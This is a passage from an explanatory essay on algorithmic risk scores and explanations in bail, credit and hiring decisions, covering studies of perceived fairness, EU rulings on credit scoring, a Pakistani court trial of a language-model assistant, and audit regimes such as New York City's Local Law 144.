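However, Dhami's rule is also a post-hoc explanation of the magistrates' decisions. Like the district rule in the invented county, it can match the outputs without showing which facts produced them. Prosecutors presumably oppose bail more often when the charge is serious and the record is long, so a magistrate who weighed the charge and the record but ignored the prosecutor could also agree with the rule most of the time. San Diego's judges are harder to defend in this way, because they behaved differently in paper cases than in court. But the paper cases were also simpler and were decided without lawyers present, which may explain some of the difference.

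The evidence therefore suggests only that stated reasons are an unreliable guide to how judges decide, and that they often make the process sound more thorough than it was. The extent of this exaggeration is uncertain because researchers can't directly inspect a judge's reasoning, just as defendants can't inspect how COMPAS calculates a score.

### Is it a double standard to ask more of software?

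If judges' reasons are also incomplete and produced after the fact, it may seem unfair to reject software for the same fault. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

Zerilli and colleagues base their argument on the purpose of a justification. When a court reviews Daniel's case, it asks what the judge believed and was trying to achieve, without examining which neurons fired. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called explaining behavior through beliefs and goals the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithms should give explanations at a comparable level, and that rules requiring an account of a system's inner workings go further than anyone needs.

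Zerilli and colleagues are right that "a human would explain it" is a poor argument on its own. The San Diego judges could have explained their decisions fluently without mentioning the prosecutor. Comparing software with judges also helps to separate two complaints that people often confuse, that software's explanations are unfaithful to the computation and that nobody can act on them. Judges' explanations can be unfaithful too, and the best reply to Zerilli and colleagues concerns the second complaint.

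A judge's reason has consequences even if it had no part in causing the decision. Frederick Schauer explains in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that this is because a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If a judge writes that Daniel must attend monthly meetings because he missed a hearing in the past two years, that reason applies to everyone else who did. Daniel's lawyer can appeal on the ground that one missed hearing isn't enough to justify the meetings. The following week, another lawyer can ask why a defendant who missed two hearings has no meetings. The judge then has to treat the cases alike, find a relevant difference, or withdraw the reason.

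A list of SHAP weights creates no such commitment. If the missed hearing comes first in Daniel's list and last in the next defendant's, the two lists don't contradict each other, and the model will compute the next score exactly as before.

But the reply depends on judges giving reasons that rule out some decisions in later cases. "Having considered all the circumstances, the court orders monthly meetings" is compatible with any later decision. Even a specific reason may not constrain the judge if he can pick a new one each time. Suppose the law allows judges to consider nine facts, and each counts against 30% of defendants, independently of the others. Then 96% of defendants (1 − 0.7⁹) have at least one fact against them, and practically all have at least one in their favor. A judge who may mention whichever fact is convenient can justify almost any decision about almost anyone. Giving reasons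 constrains judges only when they have to say which facts were enough and what would have changed the result.

Someone must also compare the cases. Written appeal judgments fit this description well, since lawyers read them and later courts follow them, but a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes does not. The judge may give reasons aloud or on a form, other trial judges are usually free to disagree, and Daniel's case could be over before an appeal court considers his monthly meetings. Many of the decisions that use scores are made at this lower level.

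A software explanation can also work as a commitment, if a court system announces that it will treat the explanation as a binding rule. If the court system did this with the simplified rule about pending charges and missed hearings, that rule would replace the model, and the man with no conviction would get level 2 instead of the PSA's level 1. The PSA's published point table already works as a commitment. It gives three NCA points to every defendant who has a pending charge, which is more consistency than anyone can demand of a judge. But only the institution that adopted the table can be asked whether three is the right number.

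The reply therefore justifies treating a judge's reasons differently from a generated explanation when those reasons are specific and a court reviews them. It gives much less support to the idea that a human signature makes a decision accountable, and it offers little evidence that the judge checked the score. Daniel's judge could apply the reason about missed hearings consistently for years without learning that the court's record was wrong, or that Daniel was in hospital that day.

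### Blame without control

Institutions demand reasons partly to know whom to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that systems that learn from data create a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems a fair target for blame because the designers can't fully predict what the system will do and the users can't fully control it. Supporters of explainable AI hope explanations will close this gap by letting people trace a decision back to a human, but Lima and colleagues think explanations may widen it.

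The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which people blame someone in response to the reasons behind that person's conduct. A system that prints reasons for refusing a loan seems to have such reasons. It may also seem answerable in the philosopher David Shoemaker's sense, which depends on being able to cite the reasons for one's actions. Yet blaming the system achieves little, because punishing software would be meaningless.

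Lima and colleagues also worry that designers could exploit the false impression that people control their own scores to make those people scapegoats. They would prefer models that people can read directly and binding regulation of the companies that make them.

They say less about the people who use the scores, but the reasoning also applies to judges. Suppose a wrong score leads Daniel's judge to jail him, and the report had listed "pending charge" as the main factor. The vendor can say that it disclosed the factor and left the decision to a human, which makes the judge look careless. But the judge's control depends on things the list did not provide, such as time to look up the charge, access to the record, and freedom to disagree without penalty. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator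 absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

This risk affects how a duty to give reasons should be designed. If judges are asked why the score was right, when only the vendor could know, they will either say nothing or copy a rationale. They can truthfully say which records they checked, and they can prepare for that question. Questions about the tool's weights should go to the vendor and the court system that bought it. Laws that require human oversight raise the same problem on a larger scale.

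### When software drafts the reasons

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". They have reached a decision, tried to justify it, and found that the argument does not hold together, so they reconsider. This is the best argument that a duty to give reasons improves decisions even when the reasons come afterward. It depends on writing being difficult. A language model can produce a respectable argument for either side in seconds, so a judge who uses one to draft may never run into that difficulty. In the formula for checking, the draft does not reduce k, the effort of looking up the record, but it can reduce L, because a judge with a polished justification has less to fear from an appeal.

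*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports on the largest trial of language models in a court system, which offers some evidence on how judges use them. The trial used JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistan's trial courts. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine that covers about 128,000 court rulings and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, the assistant retrieves ten passages, writes an answer, and cites the passages in footnotes that the judge can open.

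The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges, roughly half of the country's trial judges, into three groups:

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

Judges used the assistant mainly for legal research and help with writing. Those with the specific training used it relatively more to improve and summarize text. They asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify and more likely to include something made up. The training had covered invented citations and had judges practice checking sources. In terms of the maze experiments, it moved judges toward tasks in which errors are easy to spot, since a judge can tell whether an edited paragraph still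 has the intended meaning.

The trial's measure of quality can't fully separate better writing from better-founded decisions. The researchers had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began, looking at clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. GPT chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and the specific training, and 42% for judges without the assistant. A language model might rate prose more highly because a language model has polished it. But two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinion was which agreed with GPT's choice 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). The judges had submitted these opinions as coursework, so the opinions may not be typical of what they wrote in a busy week. Readers also can't tell from an opinion whether its reasons led to the decision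 or came afterward.

Appeals are a more independent measure because they come from people who lost. The court records cover whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where larger and smaller shares of judges had received the assistant and the specific training. Where the share was 20 percentage points higher, courts resolved about 6% more cases and had 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. That is roughly four fewer appeals a year in an average district, which resolves about 29,200 cases. The change is less than 1% of the usual appeal rate, which suggests that the rate stayed about the same while courts resolved more cases.

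That is reassuring about the most obvious danger, that judges would rush out bad decisions and provoke a wave of appeals. It is weaker evidence about the danger discussed here, because people appeal when they think they can win, and a well-drafted justification for a wrong decision could discourage them. The records also cover only the first year, and appeals in Pakistan take so long that nobody yet knows how many will succeed. If higher courts overturned fewer decisions from districts with more JudgeGPT users, that would suggest better decisions, though a fluent opinion can persuade appeal judges too.

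The trial did not test automation bias. JudgeGPT assigns no risk scores, and usage, case closures, appeals and prose quality do not show how often a judge accepted a wrong answer. Judges did not report working longer hours. Their higher output may have come partly from checking less, or it may have come entirely from faster typing and research.

The chat records also show judges asking the assistant to criticize legal reasoning. A judge who asked for the strongest objections to a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it would come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions than one who asked for a justification afterward. The judge would still need to check the objections against the file, because a model can invent facts about a case, such as a dropped charge, as easily as it can invent a precedent.

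## Do explanations help the people who are scored to challenge the result?

Daniel has more reason than his judge to check his scores, and he may know things the court file leaves out, such as the fact that he was in hospital on the day of the hearing he missed. An explanation could show him which entry to dispute, but it could also convince him that nothing is wrong.

### Higher trust, fewer appeals

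Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had used AI to reach a decision against them. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

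| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The release's title slightly overstates these figures. The middle of a seven-point scale is 4, so the average participant given an explanation was roughly neutral about the reliability of the process, was still slightly wary of it emotionally, and still leaned toward appealing. But a fall of 0.8 or 0.9 points is substantial, given that the explanation did not change the ruling.

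Whether that fall in appeals is good depends on whether the ruling was sound. People who appeal a sound ruling spend money, worry for months and take up court time that others need, so they benefit from an explanation that dissuades them. If the ruling is unsound, an explanation that dissuades someone from appealing leaves them with a result they should not have, and the court never learns of its mistake.

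The release mentions no variation in whether the ruling was sound, and an average over all participants cannot separate the two cases. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases and that 20 of the rulings are wrong. One explanation reassures everybody equally, while another helps people see whether they have grounds for appeal:

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
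|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against sound rulings | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Appeals against unsound rulings | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All appeals | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Both explanations cut the number of appeals from 60 to 40. If appeal courts always decide correctly, the first explanation lowers the number of people who win from 12 to 8, and the second raises it from 12 to 16. The small fall in appeals in Pakistan's JudgeGPT trial is hard to interpret because the number of people who win can rise or fall when appeals fall.

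According to the release, explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This suggests that reassurance played a large part, since a court can treat people respectfully and still be wrong about them. These percentages are less solid than the main results because the researchers assigned explanations to the groups but did not vary respect separately. Participants who trusted the court for other reasons may have rated everything about it more highly.

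### The "applicable regulations"

If explanations work largely by signaling respect, even an explanation without content should help. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this on 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read official letters about three cases: a refugee who wanted to move to a center near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's program. The letters either had a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. They gave either no reasons or one of four kinds of reasons.

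The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to the perceived fairness of the decision on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons. The second column paraphrases the daycare letters.

| Kind of reason | Daycare letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The office follows the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity, distance and start date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
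| Counterfactual | You could have had an offer if you had considered centers further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause | The centers you chose have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The empty reason resembles "because I have to make copies" in the photocopier experiment. It gave people no information, since every public office has to follow the applicable regulations, but it had about half the effect of the cause when a human had signed the letter and a quarter of the effect when the decision was automated. In the university case with a human signature, people rated the empty reason about as fair as the two individual reasons.

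Participants also responded to what the letters said. Letters that gave individual reasons had the largest effects overall, and they narrowed the difference in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions to about 0.2 points, compared with more than 0.47 points for the other letters.

Henning and Langenbach varied the reasons, the cases and the signature, but not whether the decision was correct. Their daycare letters also show that the reason that sounds fairest is not always the most useful. Participants rated the cause, that the three centers were full, as fairer than the counterfactual. But the mother can't easily check whether the centers really are full, while the counterfactual at least tells her to add more distant centers to her list.

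### Which style do people prefer?

Earlier work compared styles of explanation with one another. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*, wrote invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze a bank account, or bumped a passenger from a flight. They explained the decisions in four ways:

- **Input influence** explanations are lists of weighted factors.
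- **Sensitivity** explanations give a counterfactual for each factor.
- **Case-based** explanations describe the most similar person in the system's training data.
- **Demographic** explanations give statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

In an online study, 325 people each saw 12 cases with either a single style of explanation or none. The style generally made no significant difference to how just the decisions seemed. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant and rated case-based explanations as less fair, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations. A real applicant usually gets one explanation from one lender, so the first result is probably the better guide to practice.

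In interviews, 19 other participants explained what bothered them. In one of the cases, an insurer refused its cheapest rate to Sarah, an experienced driver whose one accident was not her fault, and told her that a similar customer, Claire, had later had an accident. Several participants objected to judging people by what others had done, and one said it was "reducing a human being to a percentage."

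Participants liked explanations that told the person what they could do differently. One participant thought it was fair for a lender to refuse a man a £5,000 loan, because the lender had told him that £2,000 more income, or a smaller request, would have changed the decision. That advice is about his next application and doesn't help him show that the lender got this one wrong, yet it seems to have made the refusal more acceptable to the participant.

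Binns and colleagues also found that participants who felt they understood the process tended to think the outcome was deserved (a correlation of 0.36). They had not expected a strong link, since people can understand how a system reached an undeserved result. Some of the correlation may come from participants who rated everything high or low. The participants were judging fictional people's cases and could not ask for a review or appeal, so the study measured opinions about fairness, not willingness to challenge a decision.

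Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that all such explanations describe what the system did but leave out the justification people also need, meaning a reason to think that the system should work that way. Sarah might learn from a list that night driving counted against her. To dispute the premium, she may also need to know why the insurer thinks it should count.

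### A judge who barely looks

People also judge fairness by who appears to be in charge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to a seminar abstract with the same title (Hermstrüwer, 2026), the researchers also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly.

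Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer removed this difference, even when the review was brief. The difference disappeared completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues use "human-washing" to describe the danger that an institution could make a flawed algorithm look legitimate by having someone glance at its output. This is a serious concern because Allegheny County's staff could open the full records and still followed more than half of the wrong labels. A reviewer who only glances at a case would probably catch fewer mistakes. A defendant who assumes from the judge's presence that someone has checked the score may not check it, and the judge may not either. The experiments measured perceived fairness, so they do not show that human-washing reduces appeals,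 though the Dublin results make that plausible.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia), found that a hearing also narrows the fairness gap. Unlike a signature, a hearing lets Daniel say where he was on the day in question, so it could improve the decision as well as how fair people think it is.

### What European law lets people demand

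Feeling that a decision is fair is different from being able to contest it, which depends more on the law than on the wording of a letter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

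The second condition left a gap when one company calculated a score and another used it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and sells them to banks. When a bank refused a loan, SCHUFA could argue that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk a "lacuna in legal protection", and noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

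The test therefore depends on how people use the score, which is what the studies of judges tried to measure. A bank whose staff override a quarter of low scores might persuade a court that it does not draw strongly on them. Its applicants could then lose this right to an explanation of the score, even if the score decided the other three quarters of cases.

In a second case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what information a company must give someone it has scored. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by giving her neither meaningful information nor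 a sufficient reason for withholding it. When CK tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual.

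Some post-hoc explanations might not satisfy the words "actually applied". A simplified rule, even one with high fidelity, is not the procedure the company applied. A counterfactual is less open to this objection if the company gets it by running the altered data through the real system. But it describes one alternative result and not the procedure, so it is unclear whether it would be enough on its own.

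Companies often object that their scoring methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must then submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). CK might still never see the protected part, but the authority or court would make that decision instead of the company. Eric Loomis, by contrast, got only a warning that the COMPAS formula was secret.

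Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and are based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Henning and Langenbach, who cite the article under its draft number, 68c, point out that the Act doesn't specify how to provide this explanation. An agency might be tempted to use wording that people merely find fair.

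Article 86 may have little practical effect for some time. It applies only to high-risk systems, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

American credit law takes a narrower approach. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state their reasons when they refuse a loan, as Binns and colleagues note. The regulation that implements the Act has long required the specific, principal reasons, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

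### One refused loan, three disclosures

Take an invented applicant, Elena, who asks for a loan of $10,000. The lender approves anyone with at least 45 points out of 100, and she has 25:

| Factor | Elena's file | Points | Maximum | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | One | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Size of the loan compared with income | $10,000, high | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Card balance | 70% of her limit | 8 | 20 | 12 |
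| Time at current address | Five months | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| District | East | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| **Total** | | 25 | 100 | 75 |

The missed payment belongs to another customer with a similar name. Without it, Elena would have 50 points and the loan.

Suppose first that she receives a notice with four reasons: a missed payment, a loan that is too large for her income, a high card balance, and a short time at her address. She can see that the first reason is wrong and dispute it. But the notice gives no weights, so she cannot tell that correcting it would reverse the refusal. She might reasonably assume that the other three reasons are enough for a refusal and give up.

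The notice also doesn't mention her district, which came fifth when the lender compared her points for each factor with the maximum. If the lender compared them with the average applicant's points, which might be 7 for card balance and 9 for district, her card balance would drop off the list and her district could take its place.

Suppose Elena gets a counterfactual instead, such as "If you had asked for $6,000, we would have approved the loan." This is true if the smaller loan earns the full 25 points for size, which would bring her to exactly 45, and it's useful if $6,000 is enough for her. But she could take the smaller loan without learning that her file contains someone else's missed payment, and the same mistake could count against her when she applies for a mortgage.

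The lender could also have written, "If you had not missed a payment, we would have approved the loan." That would have been more helpful than the four-reason notice, because it contains the mistake and shows that it was decisive. Both counterfactuals are accurate, and each changes a single fact. A lender that wants to avoid disputes has a reason to send the earlier one, so a right to a counterfactual is much more useful if the applicant receives every change that would have altered the result on its own.

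Finally, suppose that Elena can see the procedure and the data that the lender entered about her. She can then find the wrong entry, recalculate her score and show that she qualifies. She can also see that living in the East district cost her eight points. Removing that penalty would bring her only to 33, so the objection would not win her this loan, but it might matter to thousands of her neighbors. The table compares what she could argue in each case:

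| Elena's objection | Four reasons | Counterfactual about loan size | Procedure and her data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The missed payment isn't mine" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Correcting it would get me the loan" | No | No | Yes |
| "Five months at an address says little about me" | Yes, but not how much it counted | No | Yes |
| "My district should not count" | No | No | Yes |
| "These points don't predict who repays" | No | No | No |

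Access to the procedure is the most useful disclosure here partly because the procedure is a table with five rows. If the lender used a model with thousands of inputs, Elena would need a summary, which would have all the problems of partial explanations. The procedure would also have been of little use without her own data, since the mistake was in her file, not in the rules. None of the three disclosures could support the last objection, which requires the repayment records of many other borrowers.

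### How often do people win?

Elena still has to send a letter, and someone has to act on it. There is very little evidence about how such challenges end in the courts. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the individuals whose cases went through them. In the evaluations it reviewed, the people who operate the tools reported how much time they had saved and whether they were satisfied with the results. Their answers would not show whether anyone used an explanation to correct a wrong score.

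The experiments on perceived fairness cannot show whether explanations help people challenge a result successfully, because their participants had no real decision to overturn. This may be easier to study in lending, where credit agencies receive disputes and know how they end. A researcher could vary the explanations refused applicants receive and count how many get a correction. Counting only disputes would not show whether the challenges succeeded, which is also the problem with measuring intentions to appeal.

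CK's case illustrates the effort involved. The court in Vienna sent its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022 and waited three years for the answer, although another court had already ruled in her favor. The phone contract would have cost her about €360 over that time. The Court of Justice's ruling concerned her right to information about the refusal, and she would have had to take a further step to challenge the refusal itself.

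## Can audits and outside oversight do what explanations do not?

Elena could not show that her lender's points fail to predict who repays, because she would need the records of many other borrowers. An auditor can ask for those records and look for patterns across thousands of cases. But auditors have limited time too, and a model with hundreds of inputs may be too complicated to read in full, so they have to choose what to check.

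### A regulator who can check only a few facts

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, model this choice as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender builds a credit score from many facts about each applicant and wants it to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator wants accuracy too, but also wants something else, for example smaller differences between racial groups. The regulator cannot take in the whole scoring function and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the scores on a few chosen facts.

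The game has two steps. The regulator chooses which facts the summary will cover and what weight each must have. The lender then chooses any scoring function, however complex, whose summary shows those weights. The lender's best move is to obey on the facts in the summary and do as it likes with everything else:

final score = regulator's weights on the summarized facts + lender's own choice for the rest.

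Alternatively, the regulator can allow only a short formula based on a few facts. It can then read the whole formula and set every weight, but the score loses whatever the other facts would have added.

Suppose a lender uses three yes/no facts, each true of half the applicants and unrelated to the other two. Its preferred score subtracts 30 points for a missed payment, 20 for a high card balance and 10 for living in the East district. The regulator wants the same average score and agrees about the first two facts, but wants no penalty for the district. The regulator has time to check one fact. The last column gives the average squared difference, in points, between the resulting scores and the regulator's ideal:

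| Policy | What happens | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | East applicants score 5 points too low and West applicants 5 too high | 25 |
| Audit of missed payments | The weight is already what the regulator wants, so nothing changes | 25 |
| Audit of districts | The lender drops the district penalty | 0 |
| Ban on complexity, with missed payments as the only fact | The district penalty goes, but so does the card balance | 100 |

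Many explanation tools identify the facts that account for most of a model's behavior. Here, missed payments account for 64% of the variation in the lender's scores, card balances for 29% and the district for 7%. A tool that reported the two strongest facts would capture 93% of the variation but omit the district, the only fact the regulator objects to.

Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does best with a targeted tool that covers the facts that best predict the disagreement between regulator and lender. If the concern is racial disparity, those are the facts that best predict an applicant's race, even if they predict repayment poorly.

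They also prove when a ban on complexity is better. Let L be the lender's preferred score and R the regulator's. Auditing a complex model beats a ban exactly when

error left after summarizing L − R < error left after summarizing R,

where each summary uses only a few facts. In the example, one fact summarizes the disagreement perfectly, but R needs two. Now suppose the lender also penalized five other unrelated things that the regulator objects to, at 10 points each. An audit of one penalty would leave the other five, and a distance of 5 × 25 = 125, so the ban would win with 100. A ban also does well when a few facts are enough for an accurate score, which is what Rudin reports for predicting new arrests.

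The regulator and lender may instead differ only in which applicants they care about most. Banning flexible models then does no good, because a flexible model can be accurate for every kind of applicant, while a simple one may have to give up accuracy for some to gain it for others.

These results depend on the regulator knowing what to look for. An auditor who suspects a penalty for the district will find it at once, but one with no suspicions would reasonably check missed payments first. The proofs also assume that the regulator knows as well as the lender does how each fact relates to repayment. In practice, much of that knowledge comes from the lender's own data.

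### The same game with real credit files

To test the theory, the researchers used the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables each. They simulated a lender that approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%, and a regulator that wants similar scores for minority and other applicants but can check only five facts. The approval gap below is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, in percentage points. The prediction error is the mean squared error on files the researchers had set aside.

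| Policy | Approval gap | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no oversight | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Five-fact model chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five-fact model chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

Both audited models had smaller gaps and errors than either simple model. (The paper's introduction describes 1.0 points as the reduction in the gap from a simple model, but the results table shows it as the remaining gap.) The general audit mostly examined past delinquency. The targeted audit also examined card limits and whether people paid off their balances, which are more informative about access to credit.

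In a second test, the regulator worried about defaults in a recession. Targeting made little difference, because similar facts predicted both ordinary and recession defaults.

The simple models lost accuracy mainly because they had so few facts. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the complex model's 0.0934. A commercial credit score on its own had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under a targeted audit, though the paper doesn't report the credit score's approval gap. The main results held when the researchers allowed ten or twenty facts, but an algorithm chose those facts, and nobody refined the models by hand as Rudin recommends. The test is therefore good evidence against very short formulas but weaker evidence against readable models in general. It also involved no real lender, who might have responded in ways the paper's model of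 lending leaves out.

### What can an auditor learn from each kind of access?

The regulator in this model sees a summary of the scoring function. Real auditors may have less than that, or much more:

| The auditor has | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of individual scores | Which facts the operator presents as important | Whether an equally plausible explanation would have looked worse |
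| Outputs alone | How different groups fare and, if the auditor can submit test cases, how the score reacts to a change | Whether the scores are accurate |
| The model, its data and later outcomes | Error rates, differences in error between groups, faults in the software | What officials do with the scores |
| Results of actual decisions | Whether people fared better or worse with the system in use | What would have happened to people who were jailed or refused |

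Explanations are the weakest of these options because, as Bordt and colleagues argue, an examiner who can test the system directly has little need for them.

Results matter most to the people affected, but they arrive late and can be misleading. Blattner and colleagues point out that a regulator who sees many defaults can't easily tell whether a bad model or a bad economy caused them, and that lenders who fear fines may become too cautious. The researchers favor combining checks on the model before it is used with penalties for bad results.

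An accurate score can still lead to bad decisions, so Raji and Liu want evaluators to test the score and the decision-maker together, as the Dane County trial did. An organization under audit can often influence the audit's findings, whatever access the auditors have.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is one of the first laws to require audits of this kind. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

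The audits rely on the tool's outputs. For each race and sex, the auditor calculates the share of candidates whom the tool selects, or the share who score above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure.

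In the lending model's terms, this is a targeted audit because it measures group differences directly. But the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose candidates at random would also have ratios close to 1.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding the audits that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, so the law did bring some possible discrimination into the open. The researchers also found several reasons to distrust the figures:

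- **Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown.
- **Other employers' data.** The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, even though employers set different cutoffs. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.
- **Artificial data.** About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real candidates. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator.

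Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 in 150 and the ratio 0.6. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

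The rules leave much of the audit up to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

Nobody knows how many employers comply with the law. When 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may not use such a tool.

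The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The department found one problem among 32 companies, and the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a page from a vendor in the audit business.

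The department then promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts Local Law 144 audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The promise is a modest result, and it came from an audit of the department's enforcement, not from the hiring audits. The New York City Council also ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

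### Two audits of RisCanvi

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate the risk that prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves, behave violently in prison or break the terms of their sentence. The short version has ten items and the full version has 43. The ratings go into reports for judges who decide on parole and other forms of release. Eleven years after the launch, an official confirmed that RisCanvi had never had an external audit, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

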